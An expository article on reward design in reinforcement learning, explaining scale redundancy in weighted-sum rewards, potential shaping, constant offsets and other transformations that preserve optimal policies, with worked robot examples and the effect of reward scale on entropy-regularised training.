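# Scale redundancy in reward weights, and removing it by fixing one weight, in reinforcement learning

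## Reward components, weights and optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and the people who set up the task decide how to compute it. They usually have several aims. For example, a walking robot should move fast, use little energy and stay on its feet. The usual way to combine such aims into one number is to score each aim separately, multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a designer can fix one weight, usually at 1, and search only for the others. The fixed weight is called the anchor weight.

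### States, actions, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent picks an *action*, such as the voltages to send to the motors. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward.

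A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns probability 1 to a single action in each state.

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode (one run of the task), discounted where the task says so. Discounting means that later rewards count for less. With a *discount* factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

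so that at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts in full on the first step and as 0.81 on the third. Tasks that stop after a set number of steps often do without the discount. Tasks that run on without end usually need it, since otherwise the sum could grow without limit.

The environment is random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. Its *value* is its expected return, the average over those runs. An *optimal policy* is one whose value no other policy exceeds. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, restate the standard theorem that a finite task with a single discounted reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. There may be several optimal policies, all with the same value. The strict test of whether a change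 to the reward is harmless is whether it leaves the whole set of optimal policies unchanged.

### The weighted-sum reward

A *reward component* is one of the separate signals that go into the reward, and a *reward weight* is the number that multiplies it. With K components the reward at each step is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward for two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the human-like Humanoid. The three components are the distance covered in the step, a bonus for staying healthy (being able to go on walking), and a penalty for large forces on the joints. The default weights are 1, 1 and 0.5 for Ant and 1.25, 5 and 0.1 for Humanoid.

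The weight of 0.5 doesn't show how much force matters relative to distance unless the units are known, because a weight also converts one unit into another. In a mining example from Roijers and colleagues, each component is the number of kilos of some mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is money. If the mine starts to record one mineral in grams, its price per unit falls by a factor of a thousand, but the weighted sum stays the same.

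The useful property of a weighted sum is that it survives the passage from single steps to whole episodes. Suppose that someone runs a policy and keeps a separate tally for each component, discounting each tally in the same way. The average of each tally is that component's expected return, and together they form a vector, V = (V₁, …, V_K). The value of the policy under the weighted reward is then

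The expected discounted return under weights w₁, …, w_K is V_w = E[ Σ γᵗ (w₁r₁,ₜ + … + w_K r_K,ₜ) ]. Because expectation is linear, V_w = w₁V₁ + … + w_K V_K, where V_k = E[ Σ γᵗ r_k,ₜ ] is the expected discounted return from component k alone.

Here t counts the steps from zero. The second line follows because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the weights are constants, so they can move outside the expectation. The last line is the dot product of the weights and the component returns, w · V. The derivation holds only if the weights stay constant throughout the task and every component has the same discount.

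The vector V depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights. A designer can therefore run a policy many times, record its component returns, and then calculate its value under any weights without running it again. Roijers and colleagues build on this for cases where the weights become known late. If mineral prices change daily, a planner can compute in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price list, then choose from the set each morning using that day's prices.

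Some adjustable numbers in a reward are not weights in this sense. Dierkes and colleagues also tune the reward for a simulated robot arm that wipes a table. One of its seven parameters is inside a hyperbolic tangent, so doubling that parameter does not double any part of the reward. In their reward for a simulated lunar lander, four components have adjustable weights, but the fuel cost and the final reward for landing or crashing do not. Doubling the four adjustable weights therefore makes the fuel cost and the final reward count for relatively less. *Positive scaling* means multiplying the whole reward, or all its weights, by the same positive number, including any weights left unwritten because they equal 1.

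### A robot with three policies

Take a robot that has only three possible policies. The fast policy has component returns of 10 for speed and 6 for energy used. The moderate policy has 7 and 2. The idle policy stands still and has 0 and 0. Energy is a cost, so

value = speed weight × speed − energy weight × energy.

Subtracting energy lets both weights be positive. One could equally record energy as a negative component, −6 and −2, and add it. The table gives each policy's value under three pairs of weights, with the speed weight first.

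| Policy | Speed | Energy used | Value at (1, 1) | Value at (10, 10) | Value at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 4 | 40 | **7** |
| Moderate | 7 | 2 | **5** | **50** | 6 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under (1, 1), the moderate policy beats the fast policy by 5 to 4. Under (10, 10), every value is ten times as large, so the moderate policy still wins, by 50 to 40. Someone who had tried the first pair would learn nothing new about what the robot ought to do from a day of computing on the second. Halving only the energy weight, to give (1, 0.5), makes the fast policy best, because its energy penalty drops from 6 to 3 while the moderate policy's drops only from 2 to 1. With a speed weight of 1 and an energy weight of 4, standing still would be best, with the other two policies at −14 and −1.

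The optimal policies therefore depend on the ratio of the weights. *Scale redundancy* is the fact that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The table shows this for the robot, and the general proof is also short. Rescaling the weights is like changing units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses length as an example of such a scale, where multiplying every length by 2.54 converts inches to centimetres without changing which lengths are longer.

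With K weights, there are thus only K − 1 values to choose. Research on tasks with several objectives often requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, as *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does for the weighted sum. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same convention geometrically, with K relative weights lying on a simplex of K − 1 dimensions (a line segment for two weights, a triangle for three). Under this rule, (1, 1) and (10, 10) both become (0.5, 0.5), and (1, 0.5) becomes roughly (0.67, 0.33). Fixing one weight as an anchor is another way to remove the extra dimension.

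The idea is older than reinforcement learning. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles obey four axioms, the expected value of some utility function u represents those preferences. They also proved that au + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to rewards that arrive step by step and adds an axiom about time, which leaves only the positive scale factor a free.

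Some preferences cannot be represented by any set of weights. Roijers and colleagues show this with their mining example. Suppose one site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of each but less overall. The owner may prefer the mixed site, perhaps to keep two clients content, but it can happen that one of the other sites is worth more at every choice of prices. In that case, no search over weights will find the site the owner prefers.

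Strict priorities for safety raise a related difficulty, because no single weight can enforce them at every level of risk. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. Suppose the robot's weights are (1, 0.5), so that the fast policy leads the moderate one by 7 to 6, but the fast policy also has a probability p of a crash, and crashes have a weight of 1,000. The expected penalty is 1,000p, so the fast policy still wins whenever p is below one in a thousand. Raising the weight to a million only lowers that threshold to one in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues show that such a preference breaks continuity, one of the four axioms, and needs a reward of two numbers that the agent compares in order, safety first. A large enough single weight is still sufficient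 for a fixed list of policies with known risks.

### Three questions about the same reward

Saying that the weights (10, 10) add nothing to (1, 1) answers one question, but people often treat it as an answer to two others.

Which policies are optimal depends only on the reward and the environment, not on the algorithm, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant never changes them. But these policies are optimal for the reward as written, which may not be what the designer wanted. In the table-wiping task, Dierkes and colleagues compared policies trained on the default reward weights with policies trained on tuned weights, after tuning the algorithm's own settings in both cases. The policies with tuned weights wiped more dirt, with a median score of 136 against 132. They scored lower on the default reward, at 127 against 134, because a policy that leaves some dirt but keeps touching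 the table until time runs out can collect more of that reward than one that cleans quickly. Rescaling the default weights would not have fixed this, because the problem was the ratios between them.

Many algorithms maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness in the policy. A number called the *temperature* sets how random the policy is relative to differences in value. Suppose the robot picks one of its three policies at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of value divided by temperature, and the temperature is 1. Under weights (1, 1) it picks the moderate policy about 73% of the time and the fast one about 27%. Under (10, 10) it picks the moderate policy more than 99.99% of the time. Scaling the weights therefore changes the robot's behaviour even though the optimal policy stays the same. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward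 Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out every change to a reward that preserves the set of optimal policies, and positive scaling is one of them. They also work out which changes preserve two standard kinds of randomised policy at a given temperature. Far fewer changes do, and positive scaling is generally not among them.

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies, and even the same training objective up to a constant factor, and still give different results in training. Learning algorithms adjust a policy in small steps. In many of them, a reward ten times as large makes the raw adjustments ten times as large too, so a step size that suited weights of (1, 1) may be far too big for (10, 10). Dierkes and colleagues therefore treat the overall size of the reward as a separate setting from the weights when they train Ant and Humanoid with Soft Actor-Critic, an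 algorithm known to be sensitive to reward size. The best configuration they found for each task multiplied the reward by about 7.4, though one best run per task is weak evidence for that figure. Soft Actor-Critic also includes a bonus for randomness, so a larger reward can change its objective as well as how smoothly it learns.

Training also tends to stop short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms don't guarantee finding the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies and not just the top of it. Suppose a change to the reward kept the moderate policy first but moved idle above fast. The optimal policy would stay the same, but the change could still do harm if the robot's training ended on the second-best policy. Positive scaling preserves the whole ranking, which is moderate, fast, idle under both (1, 1) and (10, 10).

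## Which changes to a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged

The robot's table showed rescaling at work on three policies. The general proof takes two lines. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π, and multiply every reward by the same number c. That number appears in every term of the return, so it can move outside both the sum and the expectation:

J_c(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c rₜ ] = c E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] = c J(π).

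For any two policies π and π′ it follows that

J_c(π) − J_c(π′) = c [ J(π) − J(π′) ].

If c is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so the ranking of policies, including any ties, doesn't change. This argument holds for any environment, discount or episode length.

With c = 0, every policy has a value of zero, so every policy is optimal. A negative c reverses the ranking. Under weights of (−1, −1), the robot's fast, moderate and idle policies have values of −4, −5 and 0, so idling is best and the moderate policy, formerly the best, is the worst. The weights (−1, −1) and (1, 1) have the same ratio, so the ratio determines the optimal policies only when the signs are known. Fixing the speed weight at 1 therefore assumes that speed is desirable.

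The numerical distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward and a very large positive multiple of it rank all policies identically. They also note that a tiny positive multiple and a tiny negative multiple of the same reward are nearly equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

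### Potential shaping

Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn sooner, but these can change which policy is optimal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example. A bicycle moves between positions on the way to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it gets more reward by doing this forever than by finishing. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

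The designer can fix this by subtracting from the reward for each backward move the same amount that was added for each forward move. To do this, the designer assigns the positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds to each move's reward the new position's number minus the old position's number. A forward move still gives a reward of 2, but a backward move now gives −4, so moving forward and back gives a total of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

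Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its *potential*. *Potential shaping* adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the added terms contribute

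[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})].

The sum telescopes because each potential between the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount, −E[Φ(s₀)], and the ranking of policies stays the same.

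Klassen also shows that shaping lowers the value of any policy from state s by exactly Φ(s), so a policy whose value was within 1 of the best still is. The *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the policy's average from that state, does not change either, because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both values. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this property to sort rewards into classes with the same advantages. Scaling the reward by a positive constant c multiplies both the advantages and the gaps in value between policies by c.

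In tasks that end, the potential of the final state can change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent can finish in state A with a reward of 1 or in state B with a reward of 0. If the potential is 0 at the start, 0 at A and 5 at B, and there is no discount, shaping makes the returns 1 for A and 5 for B, so B becomes the better choice. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual remedy of setting the potential to zero in every terminal state. Time limits raise the same problem because an episode can stop in any state. At γ = 0.99, shaping adds about 37% of the last state's potential to the return of an episode that stops after 100 steps.

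*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is for reaching a goal. If the potential is set to zero at the end of each episode, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, however near the agent came, so returns alone give it no lasting guidance toward the goal. The paper's method therefore keeps the final potentials and gives up the guarantee that returns stay the same.

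Shaping also adds a redundancy to a weighted sum. If one component is a potential-shaping term whose final potential drops out, any weight on it, even a negative one, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The distance a walking robot covers in a step can affect the optimal policies, even though it has a similar form, the new position minus the old one. In an undiscounted episode of fixed length, these distances add up to the final position minus the starting one, so the final position, which the designer wants to reward, does not drop out.

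Positive scaling and potential shaping leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, and Ng and colleagues showed that little else does. Any other change can make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that it doesn't help to know that certain moves are impossible, such as passing through a wall, if the agent might be able to control which of the remaining moves it makes. Potential shaping is then still the only term that one can add to any reward without risk of changing the optimal policies.

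These guarantees hold for a fixed potential, but some methods revise the potential during training, for instance as the agent's value estimates improve. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews the extension to that case. The added term must use the newer potential for the next state and the older one for the current state, so that neighbouring terms still cancel.

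### Adding a constant to every step

Adding the same number to every reward can change the optimal policy when episodes can differ in length. Suppose one route ends after 1 step with a return of 1, another ends after 3 steps with a return of 0, and there is no discount. Adding 1 to each reward makes the returns 2 and 3, so the longer route becomes the better one. Any constant above 0.5 has the same effect, because it is added once on the short route and three times on the long one.

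Adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged when the agent collects it equally often under every policy. If all episodes last T steps, a constant b adds bT to every return without a discount, or b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with one. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, it adds b/(1 − γ). *Relative Value Learning* (2026) treats this last case as potential shaping with the same potential in every state. Setting γΦ − Φ equal to b gives Φ = −b/(1 − γ). The constant causes trouble with the two routes because the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, and a potential that is the same everywhere is zero only if b is zero. Giving the agent b on every step forever after the episode ends would repair a discounted version of that task.

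In continuing tasks, a designer can multiply the reward by a positive number and add any constant without changing the optimal policy, a fact that *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) uses. The agent may still learn differently. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that a neural network's value estimates usually start near zero. Adding a positive constant raises the true values above those estimates, so untried actions look worse than they are and the agent keeps choosing actions it has already tried.

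In tasks that can end early, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the optimal policy, so the constant counts as a reward component. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two whose rewards differ only by a constant 2 per step. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or step into a third state that ends the episode. When every reward is +1, the agent should keep moving between the first two states, and when every reward is −1, it should end the episode at once.

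Robot designers use this effect deliberately. The reward in *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to move from recordings of human motion, includes a constant for each step survived, to discourage behaviour that ends the episode early. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated two-legged walker and scored all the trained policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave clearly the best scores. With no bonus, the agent struggled to discover a basic walk, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. The comparison covers only one task and one learning algorithm, but it shows why a survival bonus needs its own weight, which has to be scaled along with the others.

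### Moving reward between next states

Sometimes a reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose that a step takes the robot onto dry floor or wet floor with equal probability and earns 4 either way. Paying 8 for dry floor and 0 for wet floor leaves the average at 4. A policy can choose the action but not the floor, so its value depends only on that average, and the change affects no policy's value. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. The exact condition is that for each state and action, the expected reward over next states stays the same:

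E[ r₂(s, a, S′) ] = E[ r₁(s, a, S′) ].

The reward for a transition that never happens can therefore be any number at all.

Unlike scaling and potential shaping, redistribution is guaranteed to be harmless only under the transition probabilities it was designed for. If the robot moves to a building where the floor is dry 90% of the time, the new payments average 7.2, while the old ones still average 4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a redistribution that is harmless in one environment can produce any expected reward in another wherever their transition probabilities differ. The problem does not arise if the reward depends only on the current state and action, because then there is nothing to redistribute.

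### The same optimal policies or the same ranking

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment with a given discount, two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution across next states turns one reward into the other.

The list is so short because the ranking includes randomised policies. Suppose the robot's choice of policy is a single decision and the speed weight stays at 1. Lowering the energy weight from 1 to 0.8 changes the values of fast, moderate and idle from 4, 5 and 0 to 5.2, 5.4 and 0, which keeps them in the same order. But a policy that picks moderate with probability 0.9 and idle otherwise moves from above fast to below it, because its value rises only from 4.5 to 4.86.

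Many more changes preserve the optimal policies alone. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them with one construction. Pick any number ψ(s) for each state, which will be the best value obtainable from that state under the new reward. Then choose the new reward r₂ so that

E[ r₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′) ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Actions that were not optimal may fall short of ψ(s) by a little or a lot, and by different amounts in different states. In the robot's case, raising the energy weight from 1 to 2 gives values of −2, 3 and 0. Moderate is still best but idle has overtaken fast. In fact moderate is the only optimal choice among the three at every energy weight between 0.75 and 3.5.

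Two weight vectors can therefore share their optimal policies without being multiples of each other. A designer can know before running anything that positive scaling leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but finding the limits of 0.75 and 3.5 required the component returns of all three policies.

| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Whole ranking | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
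| Positive scaling | Same | Same | Every environment |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Every environment, if the final potential drops out |
| Redistribution across next states | Same | Same | Environments with the same transition probabilities |
| Lowering the reward for non-optimal actions | Same | May change | Environments where those actions are non-optimal |

Only potential shaping and redistribution also preserve the randomised policies that depend on a temperature.

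All of this assumes that the discount shrinks by the same factor at each step. People often seem to discount differently. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards is 30. Before buying, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is better. There is therefore no single answer to which policy is best. Positive scaling still changes none of these signs, so it is harmless, but the telescoping sum fails because no single γ makes the neighbouring terms cancel.

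### Increasing but non-linear changes

Taking the square root of every return can change which policy is best, even though larger returns stay larger. Suppose that a safe policy always returns 4, and a risky one returns 9 or 0 with equal probability. The risky policy has the higher value, 4.5 against 4. After taking square roots, the safe policy is worth 2 and the risky one 1.5. The ranking changes because an expected value depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, and the square root shrinks the gap between 4 and 9 relative to the gap between 0 and 4.

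*ARMS* (2026) proves that, in a deterministic task, two rewards have the same optimal policies if they rank all possible runs in the same order. The ranking must be of whole runs, because applying an increasing function to each step's reward can still reverse a choice. For example, if one route gives rewards of 4 and 4 and another gives 9 and 0, the totals are 8 and 9, so the second route is better. If each reward is replaced by its square root, the totals are 4 and 3, so the first is better.

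When outcomes depend on chance, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that the only changes to the return that preserve every preference between gambles are multiplying it by a positive factor and adding a constant. The constant is added once per run, not at each step. Skalse and colleagues show that the corresponding changes to the reward are positive scaling and potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, apart from changes to transitions that the agent can never reach. Squashing a reward or taking its logarithm to reduce large values may be sensible, but it changes the objective and not just its scale.

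### Units and overlapping components

As with the mineral recorded in grams, changing the units of one component requires changing its weight in the opposite direction:

w_k r_k = (w_k / u)(u r_k)

for any positive u. The two versions have the same reward at every step, whereas positive scaling produces a different reward with the same ranking. So converting units carries no risk for learning or for randomised policies, provided that the weight changes too. Someone who switches the energy component from joules to kilojoules and leaves its weight alone has cut the energy penalty to a thousandth.

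A weight can trade off against a physical quantity as well as a unit. Forão, Fiore and Berx (2026), in *Pareto-optimal control strategies in intrinsically nonequilibrium systems*, study how best to drag a self-propelled particle through a fluid with a laser trap. Their objective puts weight β on the average work and 1 − β on its variance. The weight and the strength of the particle's self-propulsion, Pe, affect the best way to move the trap only through the combination

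2 Pe (1 − β) / (2 − β).

With everything else equal, a particle with Pe = 100 and β = 0.5 has the same optimal control as one with Pe = 200 and β = 0.8, since both give about 66.7. Someone who saw only the optimal control could not tell them apart.

Fixing one weight removes the redundancy of scale, but there can be others. Suppose that the robot's designer also penalises heat, and that the motors always give off half a unit of heat for each unit of energy. The component returns for speed, energy and heat are then (10, 6, 3) for the fast policy, (7, 2, 1) for the moderate one and (0, 0, 0) for idle. Heat is always half of energy, so the two components are *collinear*, and the total penalty is

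w₂ × energy + w₃ × heat = (w₂ + 0.5w₃) × energy.

Weights of (1, 1, 0), (1, 0.5, 1) and (1, 0, 2) all give values of 4, 5 and 0. A search that fixes the speed weight at 1 and varies the other two will find a line of equally good settings.

Such redundancies can be counted using the *rank* of a table, which is the number of columns left after dropping every column that is a combination of the others. The table here has three columns and a rank of 2, so one column is redundant. Rank alone can miss a redundancy, however. Suppose the designer replaces heat with a time penalty, and every episode lasts 100 steps. The rows become (10, 6, 100), (7, 2, 100) and (0, 0, 100), which have rank 3, even though the time penalty takes the same amount off every policy. Subtracting the idle row from the other two removes that shared amount and leaves (10, 6, 0) and (7, 2, 0), which have rank 2.

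With K components and a table of differences of rank d, there are K − d independent ways to change the weights without altering any difference between policies. Positive scaling removes one more degree of freedom, so d − 1 numbers are left to choose, as long as d is at least 1. In both examples that leaves one number, although fixing the speed weight seems to leave two. Like the time penalty, a potential-shaping component appears in such a table as a column whose entries are equal for all policies with the same starting states.

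The count depends on which policies are in the table. If the robot later learns a gait that produces heat without using more energy, heat is no longer a copy of energy and its weight starts to matter. Components that nearly overlap also cause practical problems, because large changes to their separate weights barely change the values, even though their exact rank is full.

### Choosing one representative reward

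When many rewards are equivalent, one can pick a single representative from each group and work only with those. Skalse and Abate, in the 2024 paper, use this to measure how far apart two rewards are. To remove shaping and redistribution, they choose some reference policy with value function V and replace each reward by the expectation of

r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′).

They then divide by a measure of the reward's size, such as the gap between the best and the worst policy's value. In the robot's single decision, weights of (1, 1) give the three options values of 4, 5 and 0, so a reference policy that picks each option a third of the time has a value of 3. Subtracting 3 gives 1, 2 and −3, and dividing by the gap of 5 gives 0.2, 0.4 and −0.6. Weights of (10, 10) give values of 40, 50 and 0, which the same steps turn into the same three numbers. Any distance computed after these steps is zero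 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Dividing by the size removes the scale redundancy, as fixing a weight does, but it treats all the components evenly.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to reward-robust training in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In this kind of training, a designer who isn't sure of the reward specifies a set of plausible ones. An adversary searches the set for the reward under which the current policy does worst, and the agent then improves its policy under that reward. Liu and colleagues noticed that such a set usually contains many rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so the adversary's search can merely move among rewards that rank policies identically.

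In the smallest example, an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to the same next state. Their rewards can each range from 0 to 1, so the plausible rewards fill a square. The choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, which shaping preserves because it adds the same amount to both. Replacing the first reward with this difference and the second with 0 reduces the square to a line from −1 to 1. Centring each pair around zero would preserve the ranking of the actions equally well.

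Liu and colleagues prove that replacing each reward with its representative leaves every policy's worst-case value unchanged. The proof relies on giving the starting state a potential of zero. Otherwise, the replacement could shift the values of all policies under a reward by the same amount, which cannot change which policy is best under that reward but can change which reward is worst for a policy. If the two-action decision were the whole task, always taking the first action would have a worst case of 0 on the square and −1 on the line. Rescaling each plausible reward separately would cause a similar problem, because the adversary compares values across rewards and scaling changes those values.

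In a small grid world with an explicit adversary, a persistent share of the adversary's updates in standard training went in directions that only reshape the reward. Removing those directions clearly raised the worst-case return. Liu and colleagues then tested a version that needs less computation on eight harder tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. It trains on one representative reward and replaces the adversary with either an entropy term or a KL penalty. With either term, the average return under the original reward rose in all eight tasks, by between 9% (Humanoid with entropy) and 108% (the running robot HalfCheetah with KL).

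They also put the removed shaping term back in stages on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, while perturbing the rewards. The average return fell from −188 with none of the term to −207 with half of it and −260 with all of it. This is good evidence that the shaping term was slowing training down. It is weaker evidence for the explanation about wasted search, because these runs had no adversary whose updates could be wasted. Skalse and colleagues' results imply that the entropy objective has the same optimal policy with or without a shaping term, so the gain from removing the term must come from how well the algorithm learns in a limited number of steps. Using an arbitrary shaping term in place of the learned one gave −226, with a margin of error that included the −260 of ordinary training.

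## Training objectives in which the scale of the reward matters

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c doesn't change the optimal policy when the agent maximises only its expected return. Many training objectives add another term, such as a bonus for randomness or a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. One can check such an objective by multiplying the reward by c and keeping every other number fixed. If c factors out of every term, the new objective is c times the old one and has the same optimal policy. If another term has its own fixed scale, c doesn't factor out and the optimal policy can change.

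Take a bonus that sits outside the weighted sum. Suppose that the robot's training code adds 1.5 to the value of the fast policy because the robot has rarely tried it. Under weights of (1, 1), the fast, moderate and idle policies now score 5.5, 5 and 0, so the fast one wins. Under (10, 10) they score 41.5, 50 and 0, and the moderate one wins. With V for value and B for the bonus,

cV + B = c (V + B/c),

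so multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as cutting the bonus to 0.15. The same goes for a penalty. Like the survival bonus, both have to grow with the other weights.

### Entropy bonuses and temperature

The *entropy* of a policy in a state measures how random its choice of action is:

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and with N actions it is largest, at log N, when all of them are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward at every step, multiplied by a temperature α:

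J(π) = E[ Σ (rₜ + αHₜ) ].

Multiplying the reward by c turns each term into

c rₜ + αHₜ = c [ rₜ + (α/c) Hₜ ].

Scaling the reward by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the temperature by c. The optimal policy therefore depends on the reward scale and the temperature only through their ratio.

For a single choice, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(value/α), where α is the temperature. With weights of (1, 1) and a temperature of 1, this rule gave the earlier probabilities of 27% for the fast policy, 73% for the moderate one and about 0.5% for idle. This mixture has an average value of 4.71 and an entropy of 0.61, for a total of 5.32, which is higher than the 5 the robot would get by always choosing the moderate policy. When the weights are multiplied by 10, the same mixture scores 47.7 and the moderate policy alone scores 50, because the values grow tenfold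 while the entropy stays at 0.61. The optimal probability of choosing the moderate policy is then about 99.995%. Raising the temperature to 10 as well would restore the original probabilities.

In tasks with several steps, scaling can even change which action is the most likely. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) gives the standard equation for the value of an action under this objective, in which the randomness of later choices counts towards the value of earlier ones:

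Q(s, a) = r + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ].

Suppose a direct route earns 1 and ends the task. A detour earns 0.5 and leads to a state with two equally good actions, each worth 0, after which the task ends. With no discount and a temperature of 1, the detour is worth 0.5 + log 2, or about 1.19, so the agent takes it 55% of the time even though it earns less. Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes the direct route worth 10 and the detour 5.69, so the agent takes the detour only about 1% of the time. The scale of the reward can therefore change the agent's behaviour even when a designer trains a randomised policy and then deploys only its most likely action.

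In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) leave the temperature α out of their equations because multiplying the reward by 1/α has the same effect. They tuned the reward scale for each simulated robot instead, using 5 for four robots, including Ant, and 10 and 20 for two versions of Humanoid. These scales correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the original rewards. When they tried other scales on Ant, small rewards made the policy nearly uniform, so it failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, the policy learned quickly at first, then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution for lack of exploration. They report that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune. However, the Ant runs don't isolate the effect of temperature, because a larger reward also changes how the optimiser and the value networks behave.

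### Automatic temperature tuning

Later that year the same group found a way to avoid this tuning. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replace the entropy bonus with a constraint. The agent maximises its expected return, subject to its average entropy at each step being at least some target:

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ −log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H_target.

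Multiplying the reward by c multiplies the objective by c and leaves the entropy constraint unchanged, so the optimal policy stays the same. The algorithm now sets the temperature, raising it when the entropy is below the target and lowering it when the entropy is above. With an entropy target of 0.61, the robot's temperature would settle at 1 under weights of (1, 1) and at 10 under (10, 10), and the robot would choose the fast, moderate and idle policies with the same probabilities in both cases.

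Haarnoja and colleagues also point out that the size of the rewards changes as the policy improves, so a fixed temperature that suits the start of training may not suit the end. They constrain only the average entropy across states, which lets the policy act more randomly where the best action is unclear. They compared the automatic method with temperatures tuned by hand for each task, on simulated robots with five training runs each, and found that the automatic method worked well on every robot.

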